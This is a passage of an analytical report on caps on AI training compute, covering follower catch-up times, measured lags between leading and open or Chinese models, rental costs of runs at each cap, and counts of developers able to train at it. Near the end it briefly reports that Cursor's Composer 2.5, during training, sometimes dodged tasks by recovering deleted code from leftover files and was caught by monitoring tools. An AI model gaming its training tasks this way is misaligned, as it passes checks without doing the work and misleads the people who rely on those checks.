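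The results depend heavily on the size of the student model. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but not tenfold, and that followers probably cannot fully make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage.

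A follower could keep distilling a halted leader's best model for as long as the leader sold access to it. This would bring the follower close to that model's level but little further. A treaty like Miotti's, which bans the use of models above the cap, would end that access at once. A leader could also end it without a treaty by keeping its best model for itself or a few trusted customers.

A follower that steals the leader's model weights closes the gap in a day, which no formula with a steady monthly rate can represent. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government, so China might get very capable systems soon after they do. A halt would leave thieves nothing newer to take and give the leader time to improve its security.

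The AI Futures Project therefore expects that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. This seems right, but the effect would probably take time, because followers would first absorb what the leader had already produced. Gan's formula reflects this only crudely, by making diffusion shrink in proportion to the gap.

Companies and governments can also reduce diffusion while the leader is still advancing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. In Gan's simple model, if the raw lead grew from six months to nine only because followers could borrow less, δ would have fallen by a third, and the catch-up time after a halt would rise from 12 months to 18. Followers would therefore take longer to catch up under a cap adopted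 after several years of tight security than under one adopted today.

### The lags measured in 2026

Most measurements of the lag compare the leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, so these figures overlap with comparisons between the US and China.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, compared with three months between 2023 and October 2025. For each day, the analysts took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models, open or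 closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved, allowing for their difficulty. V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek itself had chosen to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

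Tests that developers have not seen often give longer lags. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they know, whether on purpose or not. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows a similar contrast. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026), but government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

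The lag also varies by skill. In tests by CAISI, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from December 2025 overall but one from February in cyber skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it four to seven months behind in cyber, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. Newer results on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page include a lag of six to seven months in cyber for GLM-5.3, in October, and about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

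Among the richest companies, the gaps are smaller. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale and found that the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is a little over four months of progress.

All these studies date a model by its public release or announcement. Leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the true lead may be longer. Even so, the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months fits most of the measurements, and only the private benchmarks clearly indicate a longer lead.

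The catch-up time is another matter. Nobody has measured it, because no leading developer has stopped. The most one can do is put the measured leads into Gan's formula and try different shares for diffusion:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time if diffusion supplies 50% | If it supplies 80% | If it supplies 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |
| 6 months | 8 months | 12 months | 15 months |
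| 8 months | 11 months | 16 months | 20 months |
| 10 months | 14 months | 20 months | 26 months |

A year is a reasonable central guess for how long followers would take to catch up, but anything from six months to two years is compatible with the evidence. The least certain input to this estimate is the share of followers' progress that comes from diffusion. Kimi K2.5's success with so little compute suggests that this share is large, but some of that success must be due to Moonshot's own engineering, and no benchmark can separate the two.

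### The crowd that gathered at GPT-4's level

The period after GPT-4 provides a rough test of the levelling argument. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after training it with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, another model would have passed 10^26 FLOP within a year, but the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, released nearly two years later, in February 2025. Erdil (2024) observed in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that leading models had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4, after years in which each generation had been far larger than the last.

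Other developers caught up with GPT-4 while the largest training runs grew slowly. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4 scored 1.60. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 1.40, and its Claude 3 Opus, released a year after GPT-4, scored 1.67. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 on Epoch AI's index, against 126 for GPT-4, with less than a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. By the end of 2025, at least seven developers besides OpenAI had released models that scored higher than the original GPT-4: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

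Progress at the top slowed as well. The best model without reasoning training in October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.97 on Ho and colleagues' scale. That was 0.37 higher than GPT-4, released 19 months earlier, whereas the long-run trend would have produced a gain of 0.87. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.77, so OpenAI no longer led among models of this type.

So far this is what the levelling argument predicts. But OpenAI had not stopped, and in September 2024 it began releasing reasoning models. The first, o1, scored 2.28, about half a unit above GPT-4o, which is nearly a year's worth of normal progress. OpenAI pulled ahead of the other developers by using a new training method, without a much larger training run. The others copied the method within months.

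The episode is weak evidence for any particular catch-up time. Anthropic needed a year to pass GPT-4 and DeepSeek at most 21 months, but GPT-4 was a fixed target that OpenAI had already surpassed. No law kept anyone from training a bigger model, and companies may have held back for reasons of cost or chip supply that would not apply under a cap. The episode does support the claims that many developers can reach a given level within two or three years after another developer has reached it, and that the leader can pull ahead again without using more training compute.

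### Convergence without a cap

Diminishing returns might make developers converge without any legal limit, as in the model by Gundlach and colleagues in which a small developer spends $1,000 on every model and the leader's spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Better chips give both 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and better methods make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute, which counts both the operations and the improvement in methods, therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the leader. If both start with effective compute C₀, the gap in loss after t years is

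1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

The gap is widest after

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

and in the long run it shrinks by about 19% a year. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the peak comes only after nine or ten years.

At these growth rates, the small developer's loss converges toward the leader's, but the developer falls almost six months further behind every year. After ten years, its model would match one the leader had nearly five years earlier, even though the difference in loss would be very small.

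How much a small gap in loss matters depends on what people use the models for. Gundlach and colleagues point out that as the gap closes, a judge needs more and more text to tell which of two models predicts it better. For many everyday uses, models that are so hard to tell apart would be equally good. But Gundlach and colleagues also find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with many steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps in a row 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets each step right 98% of the time. Much of the commercial and military value of AI agents lies in long tasks, so a small gap in loss could remain important for years.

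The 2026 measurements show no sign of convergence in time either, as the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months to four. This suggests that followers who grow roughly as fast as the leader stay roughly as far behind. It doesn't refute Gundlach and colleagues, because they assume a small developer that never raises its budget, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have raised theirs.

A cap would let followers catch up with the leader in training compute. Suppose the leader uses 10^27 FLOP and a follower uses 10^26, with both increasing their compute fourfold a year and methods held constant. Under the scaling formula, the follower's loss is 0.030 higher. Without a cap, both use ten times as much compute 20 months later. The difference in loss has shrunk to 0.021, but the follower is still 20 months behind. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the leader stays at the cap and the follower reaches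 it after 20 months, so their losses are equal.

However, the cap helps only developers that can afford to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues' small developer can initially buy about 10^20 operations with its $1,000. At their rate of chip improvement, it would need 48 years to reach 10^27.

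## How many developers could train at the cap

A developer with a few billion dollars could reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP within a year if it could rent the chips, while one with $1,000 would need decades. Most of the companies, universities and governments that might want a model at the cap have budgets between these two, so how many of them can afford one depends largely on the level of the cap.

### The bill for one run

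If C* is the cap in FLOP, f the useful operations a chip performs each second and p its hourly rent, the chips for one run at the cap cost

C* × p / (3600 × f)

An H100 that does useful work 40% of the time delivers about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour, and this cost rises or falls in proportion to the cap.

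Two dollars an hour is now too low. In October 2026 customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the run costs $19 million. Using Nvidia's newer B200 doesn't make it cheaper. The B200 does about 2.25 times as much work as an H100, but its median price in August was $6.22 an hour, according to figures quoted by the cloud marketplace Akash Network, so the run would again cost $19 million. At the $9.52 an hour reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), it would cost $29 million.

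The efficiency of the run is even less certain than the rent. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) allows for chips doing useful work 20% to 60% of the time, and an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At the same rent, 10^25 FLOP could cost from $6 million (8-bit, 60%) to $38 million (16-bit, 20%).

The next table uses the same 40% figure and rate of $2.74 an hour, and an assumed training run of 100 days, roughly as long as those of GPT-4 and Grok-3.

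| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed | Rent for the run | Rent for a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | $1.9 million | $7 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | $19 million | $69 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $190 million | $690 million |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | $1.9 billion | $6.9 billion |

The last column is closer to what a developer pays, because runs fail and a team has to do many experiments to design the final one. A year's lease leaves 265 days for that work. Staff and data are extra, and their cost doesn't rise in proportion to the cap. A hundred researchers at $500,000 each would add $50 million a year, which is most of a year's rent at 10^25 but under 1% of it at 10^27. Skilled people could therefore be as hard to afford as chips under a low cap.

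Advertised prices are a poor guide to the cost of the largest runs. EconoTimes took its median from 36 listings, and an order for 290,000 chips would change market prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports the closest real example, Anthropic's agreement to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice the table's figure, though the deal covers more chips and may include a large premium.

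Chip rents have also risen, which makes training harder for newcomers, even though chips keep improving per dollar of purchase price. Epoch AI estimates that hourly rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median price for the newest generation of chips rising from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although some of that rise must come from more expensive chips joining the group.

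A cap would not free up many chips for others to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Together, these could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in 17 days. The company uses most of its hardware for other work, such as research and serving customers, and a cap on single runs would not reduce that demand.

### Who has trained at each level

Epoch AI's most detailed list of large models, from mid-2025, includes 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from only 12 developers. Seven are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the other two are Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. Epoch AI named another 22 models that might be above that threshold, so the true number of developers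 may have been higher even then.

The list has two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The figure for Grok-3 is fairly reliable. Epoch AI marks its figure for Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, as speculative, and it looks doubtful now that McCandlish has put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Astra above 10^26. Google may also have trained a model above that level, since Epoch AI could not estimate the compute used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So two developers have almost certainly trained above 10^26, and perhaps four.

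At 10^24, at least four more Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and 01.AI) join the original twelve, for a total of at least sixteen. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above this level in mid-2025. If each developer had made about as many of these models as those on Epoch AI's list, there would be between 18 and 36 developers.

Few developers outside the United States and China can train at any of these levels of compute. Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database by country and found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training.

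Some companies that have not trained a model at a given level could still do so. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, are not among the sixteen, though both could clearly pay for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) offers another way to find candidates. It names the twelve companies that had published a policy for handling severe risks from their most advanced models, and a company has little reason to write such a policy unless it means to build such models. Six of the twelve are missing from the lists above: Amazon, Microsoft, Magic, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Adding them gives 22 candidates, ten of them American and seven Chinese. One of the 22, Inflection, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024.

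Third Way, an American think tank, counts only seven developers at the frontier in 2026. Its list includes Mistral and DeepSeek, which both train with far less compute than OpenAI.

### Models above a line, and models near the top

Forecasters have mostly counted models, not developers. Kumar and Manning start from the world's total AI computation, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divide the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when roughly 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. Their median results are:

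| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25, total by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Models above 10^26, total by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Models above 10^27, total by year's end | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| New models that year within tenfold of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The counts in the first three rows rise steeply, while the count in the last row hardly changes. Epoch AI's forecast shows the same pattern, with about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, but only 11 near the largest run in 2030. The ranges for 2030 are very wide, from 61 to 528 for models above 10^26 and from 3 to 56 for models near the largest run. The two forecasts agree partly because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database.

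Some later evidence fits these forecasts. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold of 10^25 in the coming months. But the forecast for 10^26 may prove too high, since Anthropic reached the frontier with models trained on less compute than that.

The last row stays flat because the largest run keeps growing. If T is all the compute that developers spend on training in a year, and C_max is the size of the largest run, then the number of developers who could do a run that big is at most

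n = T / C_max

GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the 2020 training compute in Epoch AI's database, so that year's total was enough for two runs of its size. In 2024 the largest model accounted for about 10%, so the total was enough for about ten. Without a cap, total training compute (T) and the compute of the largest run (C_max) both grow several-fold a year, so the number of such runs the total could support (n) rises and falls without a strong trend.

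A hard cap fixes C_max. If T kept growing fourfold a year, room for ten runs at the cap would become room for 40 after one year and 160 after two. The count of models above a fixed threshold and the count of models near the frontier would then merge, because developers that would have trained above the cap have to stop at it, which makes the cap the frontier. On Kumar and Manning's medians, developers would release 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, but without a cap only about 15 models that year would be within a factor of ten of the largest. With a cap of 10^26, all 48 would be within that range.

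These figures are counts of models rather than developers, and many of the additional models would come from the leading developers, each of which could train ten under the cap. Kumar and Manning also include only notable models, and they warn that this misses many models well below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models at 10^23 FLOP in 2025 and rated only 156 of them notable. If a cap were set far below today's largest runs, more developers would therefore probably train at it than the forecast implies.

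### What could keep the number small

Permission is the most direct limit on the number of developers. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, a run at the cap of 10^24 needs only 290 chips, and a university could pay for it. But the developer would need approval and would have to use chips at one of the sites where the agreement gathers AI chips for inspectors to monitor. The authorities would decide whether to approve a few developers or hundreds.

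Gathering chips into a few sites would not by itself mean few developers. Colossus 2, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could host about 50 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, or five of 10^27. Who owns the sites and whom they accept as tenants matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop their own models. Google already rents chips to a direct competitor, so owners don't always exclude rivals. But a small developer has much less to offer them than Anthropic does, and would be served last in a shortage.

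Compliance adds proportionally more to the cost of small training runs. If testing, audits and legal work cost $20 million a year regardless of model size, they would add 29% to the year's compute rent at 10^25 FLOP and 0.3% at 10^27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning think legal duties could make some companies less willing to release models above a threshold.

Revenue is probably the strongest limit on how many developers could train at the cap. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If the two American companies together earned a round $100 billion a year, the six would earn $10 billion, or an average of less than $2 billion each. That would cover a year's compute rental at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but not at 10^27.

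A cap would squeeze these earnings further if it worked as the levelling argument predicts. Customers now pay extra for the best model. If a dozen models were equally good, the customers would choose on price, and if one of the dozen were free to download, nobody could charge much more than the cost of running it. A rough formula for the number of developers the market could support is

n = mR / F

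where R is the industry's yearly revenue, m is the fraction left after the cost of serving customers, and F is what one developer spends each year to stay at the cap. Take R as $100 billion and F as a year's rent plus the $70 million for staff and compliance. With m at 50%, the market could support about seven developers at 10^27 and 66 at 10^26. If competition pushed m down to 10%, it could support only one at 10^27 and 13 at 10^26. The formula divides revenue equally, which is generous to small developers.

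So the levelling could be temporary under a high cap, because each developer would earn less as more arrived, and some would give up. Those with hardware can rent it out instead, as xAI has done by renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A struggling laboratory can also sell itself. The forecaster FutureSearch gives about a 25% chance that a larger company will absorb the staff of Ineffable Intelligence, a new laboratory that arranged in June 2026 to use a large cluster on Google's cloud.

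Developers would still have reasons to enter. The compute a newcomer needs to match the frontier now grows fivefold a year, but under a cap it would stop growing. A model trained at the cap wouldn't lose its value to a rival's bigger one, though it could still lose out to one built with better methods. Better methods would also reduce the compute needed to build a given product. Some developers also don't need to make money from the model itself. Epoch AI lists cloud services and advertising among the ways Chinese firms earn from AI indirectly, and a government may pay for a national model to avoid depending on a foreign one. The market for chatbots also doesn't easily explain why Aramco has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

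### Low, middle and high estimates

To turn forecasts of models into numbers of developers, we have to guess how often each developer releases a model. On Epoch AI's list, OpenAI produced more than three models a year above 10^25, while nine of the twelve developers produced one or two in total. Two a year is a reasonable average for a developer that stays active. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 then implies 24 developers. The other columns use the same calculation with the lower and upper ends of their 90% range.

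| Cap (FLOP) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 14 | 24 | About 50 |
| 10^26 | 9 | 17 | About 35 |
| 10^27 | 4 | 9 | 18 |

The low case assumes that compute grows slowly or stays concentrated in the biggest runs. Rents would remain high, and licences would go mainly to developers with a track record. In the middle case, recent trends continue, and most developers that would have trained above the cap get permission to train at it. The high case assumes fast growth in compute, owners willing to rent it out, easy licensing, and governments or parent companies that will cover losses. All three cases describe 2028, so if the cap came into force later, more developers would be able to reach it from the start.

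For a cap of 10^27, the low and middle cases seem most likely. Five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) probably had enough chips for such a run at the end of 2025. The next group would have to find around $7 billion a year, and the high case assumes that thirteen more developers would do so in a market that might not support seven. For Ineffable Intelligence, a well-funded newcomer, FutureSearch's median estimate is 0.12 gigawatts of computing capacity. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 hardware, that would be enough for a 100-day run of nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above 10^26 but below 10^27. Newer chips would narrow the gap.

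At 10^26, the middle case of 17 is easier to believe, because 22 candidates already exist and a large company or a rich state could afford the yearly bill. The forecast for 10^25 is probably too low. Twelve developers had passed that level by mid-2025, at least four more were within a factor of ten of it, and a year's rent is less than many companies spend on advertising.

The level of the cap would also affect which countries' developers could train at it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has the equivalent of roughly 105,000 H100s. Using the whole site, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take four weeks and a run of 10^27 would take nine months. A cap of 10^27 might therefore leave one or two Chinese developers and a handful of American ones training at the cap, while at 10^26 China could have as many as the United States.

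## What still separates developers who train at the same cap

If 17 developers trained at a cap of 10^26 FLOP, their models would still differ because they would have different methods, data, chips and staff, and a few would own a better model from before the cap. The levelling argument holds only if these differences are small or fade within a year or two.

### What equal compute has bought so far

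*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the training compute of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It divides the differences in score among training compute, release period (which captures methods that everyone shares), developer, and an unexplained remainder. For the best-scoring models, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

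The top models' compute rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, which makes other factors look small and this result seem to support the levelling argument. But developers who have all reached a cap have the same training compute, so compute can't explain any difference between them, and the other factors are large. Microsoft's models scored as well as small developers' models would have with 60 times the compute, while for DeepSeek the factor was 2.3. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each operation as those at the 10th.

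On these estimates, a 41-fold difference in efficiency would lift a test score from 50% to 78%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), so a 41-fold difference in efficiency would add 0.79 × log₁₀ 41 ≈ 1.27.

The gap between two companies' best general models is probably smaller than that. Some models score badly on MMLU-Pro because their developers built them for something else. Mertens and colleagues also calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. This leaves out any compute spent on a larger model that wrote some of that text, so part of the apparent efficiency may come from uncounted compute.

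Their data also end before most reasoning models were released. Among newer models, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. It came out several months later, and improvements in shared methods over that time might account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of five or six would come from Moonshot's own skill and whatever it learned from other companies' models. Under the scaling formula, a fivefold advantage in efficiency lowers the loss above the floor by 22%. So a several-fold difference in efficiency between good developers at the same cap seems plausible, and the more efficient developer need not be the one that led before.

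Some of this difference comes from unpublished algorithms. A company that finds a more efficient training method can keep it secret and build a better model under the same cap. Individual secrets don't seem to last long, since several rivals had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. To stay ahead, a developer therefore needs a steady supply of new methods, which depends heavily on how many experiments it can run.

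### Experiments, which a cap on single runs leaves free

Before a final training run, a developer trains small models to test ideas, repeats the promising tests at larger scale, generates synthetic data, and trains some models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of this work with that of the final runs behind released models, using estimates for OpenAI and stock-market filings for two Chinese companies.

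| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo models. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work that a per-run cap would not restrict, provided each experiment stayed below the limit.

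Once a cap stopped final runs from growing, they would take up an even smaller share of the budget. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. About half of OpenAI's compute spending went to research in 2025, according to figures collected in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The same share in 2026 would be $25 billion. At the rental price used earlier, a run at a cap of 10^27 FLOP would cost $1.9 billion, about 8% of that sum, and a run at 10^26 FLOP would cost less than 1%.

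Suppose developers X and Y both train their final models with 10^26 FLOP. X spends another 10^28 FLOP a year on experiments and Y spends 10^27. At the same rental price, that is $19 billion a year for X and $1.9 billion for Y. Gan models the speed of research as

speed = φ × R^ε

where R is research compute, φ is the help that researchers get from their current AI models, and ε measures how strongly speed responds to compute. In Gan's main calibration ε is 1/2, so speed rises with the square root of compute. If X and Y have equally helpful models, X's research is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as fast as Y's. (Gan's R also includes final runs, which would bring the ratio down to 3.0.)

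Suppose X's research makes training three times as efficient every year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use for the whole field. Y, working alone, improves efficiency by a factor of 3^(1/3.2) ≈ 1.4 a year. In the last column of the next table, Y also borrows from X and closes 13% of the gap each month, as in the earlier example of a follower that takes a year to catch up.

| Years at the cap | X's efficiency | Y's efficiency, working alone | X's advantage if Y works alone | X's advantage if Y borrows |
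|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

If Y works alone, X's final run is worth nearly ten times as much as Y's after three years. X's better methods would have restored the sort of lead it lost when the cap limited training compute. If Y can borrow, X's advantage settles at about 1.6, equal to five months of X's progress. Halving the rate of borrowing would raise it to about 2.6. How well X keeps its secrets therefore matters more than its tenfold advantage in chips, and a rule requiring developers to publish their research would help Y a good deal.

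A developer that doesn't borrow needs a lot of compute even to stay a fixed distance behind the leader. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind would need half the leader's research compute to keep pace through its own work, but Y has only a tenth.

The square root is an assumption, and the estimate depends a good deal on it. Gan also tries values of ε from 0.3 to 1, which would make X's research between two and ten times as fast as Y's. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. It can quite easily in their baseline model, but it hardly helps without extra compute in their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier. They don't have enough data to settle which model is right.

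A cap might weaken this bottleneck. Experiments near the frontier now take more compute because frontier models have grown. If final training runs are capped at 10^26 FLOP, a full-scale test never needs more than that, and Y could run ten a year. X could run a hundred, but the ninety extra tests may be less useful than the first ten.

There is also evidence that finding useful ideas can take little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original research took. About half took no more than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments behind the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single eight-chip machine, so Y could repeat them 25 million times a year.

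But Barnett counts only the experiments reported in the final papers. A team may try many ideas that fail before it finds one that works, and other teams may then use far more compute to check that it still works in a large model. The catalogue also leaves out the secret methods of closed companies and all improvements to reinforcement learning. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. So a poor developer can find good ideas, but a rich one can test more of them and learn sooner which are worth using in the final run.

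Governments could limit experiments too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing work and have an independent auditor check the totals. Each company would then limit the share of its compute it uses to make models more capable, including experiments, data generation, final training and the AI systems that help with any of these. In the paper's illustration, a company cuts this share from about two thirds to a fifth. X and Y would both slow down, but X would keep its tenfold advantage, as it would under any limit set as a share of each developer's chips.

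### Data, customers and older models

Developers all have access to much the same public text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock is around 300 trillion tokens, and puts the amount used by leading models in early 2025 at about 15 trillion. A cap would make shortages of public text less likely, because training runs would stop growing. Developers would differ mainly in the data they can get privately.

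A company with many customers can see where its models fail and which answers people accept. If the customers are programmers, it may also learn whether the code worked, so the exchange can be used as a training exercise for the next model. Larsen and Dean count customer traffic towards their limit when a company trains on it. A limit on the size of a training run would include no special rule for this traffic. The computation spent serving customers would pay for itself and also produce training data, while a newcomer with few customers would have to buy or invent a substitute.

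Nobody outside the companies knows how much customer data improves a model. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the possible reasons for differences between developers, but cannot separate their effect from that of other causes. I expect the advantage to last as long as the customers stay, but a cap that made several models equally good would give them less reason to stay.

Models from before the cap are another source of private data. If OpenAI could keep GPT-6 Astra, it could use Astra to write exercises and worked answers for a new model trained within a cap of 10^26. A rival could do the same only if OpenAI sold access to Astra, and only as far as its terms allowed. Olmo 3, an open model, gives a rough idea of the size of the benefit. According to Epoch AI, it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, and its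 developers had used a stronger model's outputs along with other improvements. Those outputs therefore accounted for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's advantage would shrink as new models approached Astra's level, because there would be less for them to learn from its outputs. Miotti's ban on possessing such models would remove the advantage at once, and Aguirre's rule of adding the older model's compute to the total would remove most of it.

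### Reinforcement learning and other later training

OpenAI kept improving its models through reinforcement learning after the gain from GPT-4o to o1. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI also built o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone.

The coding company Cursor offers a cleaner comparison, because it started from a model that anyone can download. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as it had its previous model, but trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's own tests check the result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents, which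 put a company that had not pretrained its own model close to the front in one valuable skill.

This training can use a great deal of compute. The marketing firm Digital Applied reports that for an earlier model, Composer 1.5, Cursor used more compute on later training than the original developer had used on pretraining. If that is right, a cap that counted only pretraining would miss more than half of the compute used to train the model.

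Most serious rules count the compute used in later training. Scher and colleagues include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in their definition of a training run, and the European Union's guidelines count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, according to the trade publication PPC Land. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a separate hard limit on later training.

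When the cap covers both stages, a developer has to divide its 10^26 FLOP between them, and good training tasks become more valuable than extra chips. Such tasks are also hard to make. During its training, Composer 2.5 sometimes avoided solving a task by recovering the deleted code from leftover files, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch this. A rival can copy the general method from Cursor's description within months, but it would take longer to build as many reliable tasks, though AI systems now do much of that work.

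### Computation spent on the answer

A developer can also improve a model's results after training, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem one time in ten, and a test shows whether each attempt succeeded. The model has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 40. A developer with ten times the chips could therefore get much better results from an identical model.

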